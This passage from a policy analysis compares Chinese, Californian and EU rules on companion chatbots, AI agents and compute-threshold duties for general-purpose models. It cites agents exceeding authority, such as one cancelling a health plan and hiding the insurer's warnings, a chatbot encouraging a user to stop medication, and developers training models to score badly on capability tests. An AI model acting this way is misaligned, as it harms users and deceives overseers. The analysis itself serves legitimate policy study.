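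A regulator might win this case, but probably only after years of litigation, and until then neither companies nor users would know whether the ban applied. The general clauses can cover new harms, but without the clarity and speed that are the main reasons for having a list.

EU consumer law has had such clauses since 2005, when its directive on unfair commercial practices banned misleading and aggressive selling in general terms. In the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace that directive, the European Commission describes it as a general safety net and reports that the principles in EU consumer law have served a varied market well. The Commission also found gaps and legal uncertainty in the law, and notes that the directive predates influencer marketing and in-app purchases. A sensible list probably needs both narrow bans for known abuses and a general clause that regulators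 can use against new ones while legislators catch up.

### A catastrophe that nobody intended

A ban that depends on intent does almost nothing to prevent unintended harm. If a terrorist used a laboratory's AI system to help make a virus, only the terrorist would have intended the deaths. HB 149 expressly states that someone else's use of a system for a banned purpose does not by itself make the developer liable. The EU's original bans do not mention weapons, and its ban on manipulation would not necessarily cover a model that helps to make one.

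The new image ban is a better model for legislators. Whatever the provider's intent, it forbids the release of a system that can foreseeably produce a specific result unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Legislators could write the same rule for step-by-step help with making a pathogen. The rule would apply before anyone died, and a regulator could check compliance by testing whether the system gives that help.

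Such a rule would still leave gaps. The image ban covers outcomes that users can reproduce, and a disaster that has never happened is hard to reproduce in a test. The ban requires safeguards that match the state of the art, which may not be good enough when one failure could kill thousands of people. It applies when a provider puts a system on the market or into service, so a company could develop a dangerous model in its own laboratory without breaking it.

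## China's rules for companion chatbots and AI agents

China has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act. Its regulators write a separate rule for each new kind of AI service, and the rule applies to companies that offer that service to the public. Which rule applies therefore depends on the type of product, though most of the duties are harm-based and a few give users rights. Ministries can issue these rules without a vote in the legislature, so they can prohibit a new practice much faster than the EU can add a ban to Article 5 of the Act.

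The first such rule, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI in August 2023. In spring 2026, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), regulators issued several more documents within a few weeks, covering companion chatbots, the ethics review of AI projects, humanoid robots and, in draft, digital humans. These rules add to the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which applies to organisations that handle personal data. Article 24 of that law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their interests and refuse a decision made by software alone, much as under Article 22 of the GDPR.

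### What a companion chatbot may not do

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend or lover, and keeps up the relationship over weeks or years. Chinese users have created lovers modelled on television characters and recreated dead relatives with customised voices, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. In April 2023 the developer MiniMax removed its companion app Glow from several app stores over pornographic content. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operators of another app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content that harmed minors.

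In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, and four other agencies issued rules for companion chatbots. These "interim measures", a common form of binding regulation in China, took effect on 15 July. They cover AI services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer sustained emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt as long as they don't offer that kind of interaction.

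Article 8 lists what providers may not do, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa. The article first bans generating content that endangers national security, incites subversion or goes against "socialist core values". It then bans content that damages users' health, for example by encouraging or glorifying self-harm, and content that tricks them into revealing private information. A country that borrowed this list for its consumer protection would need to remove the political censorship.

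One ban covers pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Another covers psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 also bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or control users' minds. These provisions protect adults as well as children.

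Providers must also step in when a user clearly shows signs of attempting suicide or is suffering a serious financial loss, and must notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users have to give their age and, where needed, this contact when they register. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation, but the final version requires only "necessary" measures such as offering help. Both versions reduce users' privacy, because the company can only spot a crisis by monitoring very intimate conversations.

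The strictest rules protect children. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, virtual relative or similar intimate relationship, and need a parent's consent before offering other companion services to a child under 14. They must identify minors and switch them to a mode with time limits and parental controls. China's national ID system makes checking ages easier than in most countries, but Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that children can register with an adult's ID or phone number.

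Under Article 18, every user gets a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Signs of addiction trigger a separate, prominent warning that the user is talking to software. Some summaries, including Sixth Tone's, suggest that only users who seem addicted get the two-hour reminders, but the University of Cologne reads the rule as applying to everyone. The rules do not define "continuous", so an app could perhaps restart the clock whenever a user takes a short break.

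The list would make it easier to act against the chatbot that praised a woman with bipolar disorder for giving up lithium. Under the EU's ban on exploiting a disability, a regulator would have to prove that the chatbot took advantage of her illness, whereas a Chinese regulator could start from the fact that it generated content that damaged her health. The company would reply that the clause mentions only self-harm and suicide as examples, and that stopping a medicine is neither. The regulator could reasonably answer that the wording leaves the list of examples open.

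A bigger weakness is that the rules apply to the woman with bipolar disorder only if she was using a companion service. A writing assistant can become a confidant over several months of late-night conversations, even if the company never marketed it as one. The rules don't explain when emotional interaction becomes "sustained", and largely leave providers to judge. 董 and 汪 (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University who submitted their article while the rules were still a draft, criticise how the rules identify vulnerable people and propose adding users' mental state as a factor. That would help her, but the company would have to learn about her illness.

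### A trigger based on the number of users

A provider must assess the safety of a companion service when it launches the service or adds related features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider sends the report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews these reports on paper every year and can order a company that skipped the assessment to carry one out. App stores must check that the provider has done the assessment before they list a companion app.

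The later assessment can use information that did not exist at launch. A start-up with 3,000 test users has to guess how people will behave. By the time it has 100,000, it can report how long they stay, how old they are and how it handled those in crisis, all of which Article 23 requires it to examine. Rare harms also happen more often as an app gains users. If one user in 20,000 takes dangerous advice from a chatbot each month, an app with 100,000 monthly users can expect five cases a month, and one with 345 million can expect about 17,000.

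This differs from a compute threshold, which singles out powerful models however few people use them. The provider of a companion app built on a small, free model has to report once enough people use it. A company that offers a far more capable model to 500 chemists does not, because the model isn't a companion service and has few users. Counting users suits harms that affect many people a little at a time, but it works badly when a single user could do enormous damage.

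The assessment covers eight areas, including training data, emergency procedures and complaints, but Just Security notes that emotional dependence is not one of them. Regulators can only infer dependence from figures such as the time people spend on the app. The company also carries out the assessment itself, so the report shows regulators what the company chose to measure.

### Doubao and Qwen shut their custom agents

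Doubao, made by ByteDance, and Qwen, made by Alibaba, are the two most popular AI apps in China, with roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both let people create "agents", mostly chatbots with a fixed name, personality and tone rather than software that acts on its own. On 3 July ByteDance told Doubao users that the feature would close on 15 July, the day the companion rules took effect. The next day Alibaba announced that Qwen's "humanlike interactive agents" and user-created agents would close on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had already removed the companion feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June.

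*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments". Press accounts of Qwen's notice give dates but no reason, though the phrase "humanlike interactive agents" closely resembles the title of the new rules. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an internet analyst who suggests the companies wanted to improve compliance and spend less on features that make little money. Three competitors closed similar features within about two weeks of the same deadline, which is strong evidence that the rules contributed to the closures, even if the companies also used them as an excuse to cut costs.

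The closures went further than the rules required. The rules don't ban companions for adults, and many of the custom agents were tutors or assistants for particular tasks, which are exempt unless they offer sustained emotional interaction. Sorting millions of user-made characters into companions and tools would have taken a lot of work, and a mistake could have led regulators to suspend the whole app. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on a dead relative or talked to every day for two years.

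The closures did not end the use of companion chatbots. ByteDance pointed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, and gave them until 15 October to move their data. Other companion apps reported an influx of users. Regulators may consider this an improvement, since people who want a companion now use an app that its owner has to assess as a companion app. But Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, still described age checks as something the app "may" require. If users move to small apps that ignore the rules, regulators will learn of problems only after someone gets hurt.

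### California lets users sue

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before China's rules. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and maintain a relationship over several conversations. Bots that companies use only for customer service are exempt, as are many video game characters. The operator must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Most of its other duties concern users the operator knows are minors.

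| | China's companion rules | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Service offers the public sustained emotional interaction | Chatbot is capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship |
| Emotional dependence | Provider may not induce it at any age | No general rule |
| Break reminders | Every two hours, all users | Every three hours, known minors |
| Virtual partners for minors | Banned | Allowed, with safeguards against sexually explicit material |
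| Before launch | Safety assessment | None |
| Main enforcement | Regulators and app stores | Lawsuits by people the violation injured |
| Money | Fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

California's test for which chatbots are covered looks more like a capability-based rule, because it depends on what the chatbot can do. It could cover a general assistant that has become somebody's confidant, even if the company sells it for homework. But the law doesn't ban making adults dependent, so this would change little for the woman who gave up lithium. She might have a claim if the chatbot encouraged suicide and the operator had no procedure to prevent it.

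The right to sue could cost companies more than the Chinese fines. Suppose an app knows that a user is 15 and fails to show her a reminder on 30 nights when she chats for more than three hours. If a court finds that this injured her and treats each night as a separate violation, the company owes her at least $30,000, which is about the maximum Chinese fine, for a single user. She or her parents would first have to discover that the law entitled her to reminders, and then prove that missing them harmed her. A Chinese inspector could find the missing reminder by using the app for two hours.

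The two laws also rest on different ideas about users. 辛 (2026) compares China's draft with the laws of New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, and argues that American law treats the chatbot as a neutral tool and leaves adults to decide how close they get to it, except in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law, in this account, treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. This describes the duties fairly but leaves out who controls enforcement. California's law lets users sue the company, whereas the Chinese rules give users a complaints channel and leave penalties to officials.

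### Three kinds of decision for AI agents

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese ministries and agencies issued a document on AI agents, meaning software that plans and acts, under a title that translates as *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes an English translation, calls it the first Chinese document to treat agents as a separate subject of regulation rather than as another use of chatbots.

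The document sorts an agent's decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed the authority they gave it.

Under the Chinese scheme, the office agent that cancelled the staff health plan might be free to sort email but need the manager's approval to end a smaller contract. Only the manager could decide to cancel staff insurance, so the agent would have had to ask before cancelling the plan. Even if the manager had let it end contracts, archiving the insurer's warnings would have violated the right to know. The scheme applies to each decision, so it also covers agents with no fixed purpose, which is an advantage over the EU's high-risk list.

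Limits on what an agent may do without approval can fail to stop damage done in small steps. Suppose a shop lets its agent place any order under 500 yuan without asking. In a week, the agent could place 200 orders of 480 yuan and spend 96,000 yuan on unwanted phone cases without exceeding its authority on any order. A limit on total spending would solve this case, but only if someone anticipates the problem. Requiring approval at every step is also unreliable, since a manager who sees 60 requests a day will soon approve them without reading.

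The strictness of the controls depends on the sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to use measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the document relies on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow industry rules. An office tool cancelled the health plan, so the case would fall under the lighter controls even though a patient lost her treatment. Sorting by sector therefore brings back some of the problem that sorting by decision had solved.

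### Whether the agent document binds anyone

The official text calls for clearly defined boundaries between the agent's decisions and the user's, but it doesn't list which decisions belong in which group. A company couldn't use it to find out whether its agent may cancel an insurance policy, for example. Some accounts go further than the text and treat these limits as law already in force. Pan Helin, an expert on a committee of China's industry ministry, told Ma and Zhang that the document "explicitly" defined the boundary and that users must keep a right of veto under any model.

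The form of the agent document also suggests that it does not bind companies. The companion rules were issued as a numbered ministerial order with penalties and an effective date. The agent document's sections on security and governance contain no penalties or effective date, and much of their wording is about researching, exploring and encouraging. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the Chinese government's website, calls it "implementation guidelines". An official of the internet regulator described it as a way of carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy, in an interview translated as Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

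The document sets out which rules ministries should prepare and gives companies an idea of what to expect, since Chinese regulators often turn such documents into standards and binding rules. It supports mandatory standards for health care, transport, media and public security. A standards committee known as TC260 has published a 90-page study of agents that identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them priorities for the next year or two.

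Companies have also made commitments. In July 2026 the Internet Society of China, an industry body, released a pact on personal data and agents. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu and other companies joined. In November a state research institute and companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi launched a broader convention. Its eight commitments range from protecting users to speeding up the use of agents in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

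The State Council wants more than 70% of the country to be using AI agents and similar products by 2027. The official who presented the document named unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks of agents, but a regulator who wanted to pause a popular agent would be working against the 2027 target.

### Courts look for fault

If an agent causes a loss today, the injured person has to rely on ordinary civil law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes, under which someone who sues over harm from AI generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute sets a different rule (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*). The court chose a fault test to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. The guidance creates no new law, but it tells judges across the country how to apply the Civil Code.

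Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how dangerous it could be, what the defendant did to prevent harm, and whether the defendant could foresee and control the risk. The AI system itself cannot be liable. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, according to an official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers have compared with users. She also finds that the standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot.

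Under this guidance, the employee who lost her health insurance could sue both her employer and the company that sold the agent. Her employer let software cancel any contract without a signature, and a judge could well find that careless. The seller would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, because the agent's autonomy is a reason to expect more care from the seller. The guidance is much better for her than the Texas approach, which depends on intent.

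She would have trouble getting evidence, because the agent's logs belong to the employer and the seller, and the guidance lets courts demand a developer's internal records mainly in copyright cases, where the company has to show what it trained on. If both companies took reasonable precautions and the agent still managed to cancel the plan, nobody was at fault and she bears the loss herself. Under strict liability, the seller would pay whether or not it was careless.

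Although the document on agents is not binding, a judge deciding whether a company took proper precautions could ask why its agent hid information from users when three government bodies had written that users must keep the right to know. The companion rules could play a similar role in a lawsuit over a suicide if the provider had never asked for an emergency contact.

### No rule triggered by computing power or ability

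None of these binding rules depends on how much compute a model took to train or whether it can do something dangerous. The closest wording is in the 2022 and 2023 rules, which require services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to register their algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists registration among the main duties of recommendation and deepfake services. But social mobilisation capability belongs to the service rather than the model. A short-video app with a simple algorithm has it if enough people watch, while a model that can help design a virus does not have it as long as it stays on a company's own computers.

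The ethics review rules of April 2026 come closer to regulating by capability. They require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. China's general rules on research ethics, issued in 2023, already require this second review for some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health. This requirement is based partly on what a system can do, but it depends on the research team's description of its own project, and the rules set no numerical threshold or test for how autonomous a system must be.

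Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a proposed model law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that would go further by licensing high-risk AI activities and putting special duties on foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. The legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no official draft. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that a unified AI law would be premature or unwise because the technology changes quickly. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI but sets no detailed duties.

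Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, appears mostly in non-binding documents, chiefly the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260 first published in 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, grades risk by the setting in which a system operates, its "level of intelligence" and the scale of its use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. This resembles a capability-based rule, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the non-binding framework is better read as a preview of future standards. Version 2.0 also added a principle on preventing loss of control. China Daily quotes a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory who linked the framework to the long-term survival of humanity.

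Official concern has grown since then. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, TC260 had published version 3.0 of its framework.

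According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts remain doubtful about stories of agents running out of control. They think these stories assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can in practice cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. This is a good argument for building such limits into every agent, but a weaker one against requiring them by law, because a company in a hurry may skip them and a capable agent may find a password that gets around them. The argument also covers only agents, and does not address a person who uses a model to plan an attack while in full control of it.

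### Speed, internal testing and fines

Regulators published the draft companion rules on 27 December 2025, and the final version took effect 200 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's dates. The EU's ban on undressing tools took eleven months from the scandal, and Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so China is the fastest of the three by this measure.

The comparison is too favorable to China because it starts with the draft rules. MiniMax withdrew Glow in April 2023, so the problem was at least partly visible more than three years before the rules took effect. Officials could still act in the meantime. They summoned Zhumengdao under older rules, and on 26 June 2026 Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 AI agents from platforms for various violations. Regulators can write a separate rule for each service quickly once they decide to, but someone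 has to notice the new service first, and until then it falls under whatever older rules happen to fit.

These rules largely do not cover the use of AI inside a company. The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The companion rules also cover only services for the public, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that internal use and research would probably fall outside them. A company could therefore let 2,000 of its engineers use its most powerful agent for a year before any of the service rules applied. If the agent broke into another company's network during that year, the police could investigate under criminal law, but no AI regulator would have examined the agent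 in advance.

The ethics review is the exception, since it happens before a project starts. The company's own committee can do the first review, or the company can hire an outside centre, which may not then also do the expert review. The ethics review could catch an obviously reckless experiment, but it is much less likely to catch a dangerous ability that appears halfway through training, because the committee has approved the project by then.

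The fines are very small. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it breaks the companion rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious. If the violation harmed someone's life or health, the range is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. The EU's maximum for a large company that uses a banned practice is more than a thousand times higher. For Doubao, the Chinese maximum would be less than a thousandth of a yuan per monthly user. The 2023 rules on generative AI set no fines of their own. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) noted that the final version dropped those in the draft.

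These amounts apply only when no other law sets a penalty. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that misused intimate conversations could face a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. The power to suspend an app matters far more to a company like ByteDance than any of the fines in the companion rules. Doubao and Qwen closed their custom agents before regulators had fined anyone under those rules.

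The threat of suspension works well against a large company with an app store listing and a reputation to protect. It works less well against a small operator, which can close one app and open another. It is also weaker against foreign operators, since the companion rules probably don't cover services run from abroad. Nor does it help an injured user, who gets no share of a fine and may lose a service she relied on.

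## The EU's computing threshold for general-purpose models

One set of duties in the EU's AI Act depends on how much computing power was used to train a model, which is not true of any of China's binding rules. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP has to notify the European Commission and look for large-scale dangers in the model, whatever its customers plan to do with it. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk rules but left these capability-based duties in place.

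### How a model enters the upper tier

The Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP, because it performs only one task. Providers of models in the lower tier must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

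The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Article 51 puts a model there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such abilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies.

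A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the run starts. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before anyone uses it.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model lags behind the most advanced ones. Safeguards don't count as evidence. If a model contains the information needed to culture a dangerous virus but refuses to give it, the Commission bases its assessment on that information and treats the refusal as a precaution the provider has to take anyway. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the guidelines set no deadline for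 its answer.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, it must consider the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, the benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes a wide reach once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. From six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons.

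*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins, although its developer trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument relies partly on the type of data the model takes in and produces. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, and the Commission's guidelines suggest it is not, since they exclude models that simulate the weather or physical systems. A model could therefore be dangerous in biology and fall outside both tiers because it cannot do enough other things.

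### Working out the number

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. One is the familiar multiplication of chips, speed and time, adjusted for the share of capacity in use. The other starts from the model's design. For a dense language model, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or part of a word), the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict the next token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic, or roughly four more operations, which gives the 6 in the formula.

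Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU threshold and below the 10^26 threshold that several US states use.

Many developers now build "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on such models, includes only the active parameters in the formula. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion of them at a time, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the provider would not have to submit a notification.

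The threshold also misses a small model that learns from a large one through distillation. Suppose the company with the dense 400-billion-parameter model trains a second model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are the better half of two trillion generated by the large model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including the discarded half. Generating a token takes only the forward pass of a training step, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission does not count the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model, although the small model gets much of its ability from the large one.

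| Model | What the Commission's method counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | All parameters | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts, same size and data | 40 billion active parameters | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Small model trained partly on the dense model's answers | Its own training and the private answers | 3.4 × 10^24 | No |
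| The same small model, if the answers were already public | Its own training only | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may actually have used 1.1 × 10^25. This makes the threshold imprecise for models close to it, though a company planning a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP could not plausibly overlook that it would cross the threshold.

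### What providers in the upper tier must do

Article 55 adds four duties. Providers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and tampering.

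These duties last from the start of the main training run until the end of the model's life. The European Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model, so renaming an update does not end the duties. Letting anyone download the model does not end them either, because the exemption for open-source models does not cover the upper tier.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

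- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over the model
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks their model might pose, including threats to fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions these threats alongside the four risks.

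A signatory writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers and states when a risk becomes unacceptable. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that repeat what a textbook explains, and the next might cover models that help beginners past the steps where they usually fail. The company decides in advance what it will do if tests put a model in the higher tier, such as delaying release until the safeguards are better. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for demanding tiers and numerical indicators without enough guidance on turning them into a working system. Two companies could get the same score on the same test and reach different decisions about release, each following its own framework.

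The Commission can challenge such a decision. Since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first test of these powers will probably involve the AI agents that attacked outside organisations during testing in 2026.

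A recall works for a model that customers use through the company's servers, because the company can switch it off. It does much less for a model that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters most for those models.

The duties can also apply to a model that the company never sells. The Commission treats a model as on the market if its maker uses it for internal work that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model used only for research is probably not covered, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in development that are not yet on the market. *Beyond Training* notes that, according to recent legal research, the Act covers most internal use of AI systems, but that nobody has worked out in detail what this requires while the system is running.

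### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 models whose developers probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number is certainly higher now. The 33 come from twelve developers, including the large American companies, Mistral in France, Saudi Aramco, and Huawei and ByteDance in China. Some of these developers may not offer their models in the EU, and most of the models came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

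The earliest model on the list is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after training it with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold that only the leading models reach today would have to be 25 times higher to single them out in two years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

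Most of these figures are estimates, because few companies publish their training compute. For many models, Epoch AI estimated the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute it already knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider can tell that a company trained a very large model, but often can't tell whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

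The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without amending the Act itself, but it has not done so. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, and its page for providers describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission does not seem to have designated any model below the threshold or published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires it to keep (European Commission, *Article 52*). Until it publishes the list, a business that wants to know whether its supplier's model is in the upper tier has to ask the supplier.

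### Why regulators chose compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips, which they cannot do with an idea or a published algorithm. And compute can be measured as a number. The alternatives are harder to write into law. Legislators who wanted to regulate models that are "good at chemistry" would have to choose a test, and developers could train their models to do badly on it.

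Compute is also known before training starts, whereas a capability test needs at least a partly trained model. Almost all developers fall below the threshold. A start-up that adapts an existing model to answer calls for dentists will not come near 10^25 FLOP, so it doesn't need a lawyer to work out whether it is in the upper tier.

The weakness here is that regulators mostly rely on what companies tell them. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. The AI Office can demand documents and listen to whistleblowers, and a false figure could lead to a large fine. But a company could try to conceal a training run by splitting it among several data centres, and the office would have to know what to ask for to discover this.

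### A fixed number drifts in two directions

Every year more models of ordinary ability pass 10^25 FLOP, because chips get faster and companies spend more, and this makes the threshold too low. But developers also keep finding training methods that need less compute, which makes it too high. If these methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a newcomer could match the dense model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP two years later with 9 × 10^24, without notifying anyone.

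Raising the threshold fixes the first problem and worsens the second. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. It also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move to 10^26 FLOP and review the number regularly. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10^26.

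A higher threshold would save work at companies whose models pose no unusual danger. But those companies can already avoid the extra obligations by showing that their model lags behind the leaders, and would mainly need the Commission to answer quickly. Companies with a dangerous model below the threshold have no reason to come forward. It therefore seems better to keep the threshold fairly low and have the Commission decide these requests faster.

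The Act's definition of the upper tier causes a related problem. High-impact capabilities are those that match the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise as models improve. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen is in the upper tier while it is among the most advanced. An equally capable model released two years later could fall outside the tier, even though a pathogen made with its help would kill just as many people. In its 2024 document, the Commission explains that the level can rise because society may adapt to more advanced models. That is plausible for some dangers, such as phishing emails, which people and software can learn to spot, but hospitals will not adapt to an engineered virus in two years.

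### Small changes to a finished model

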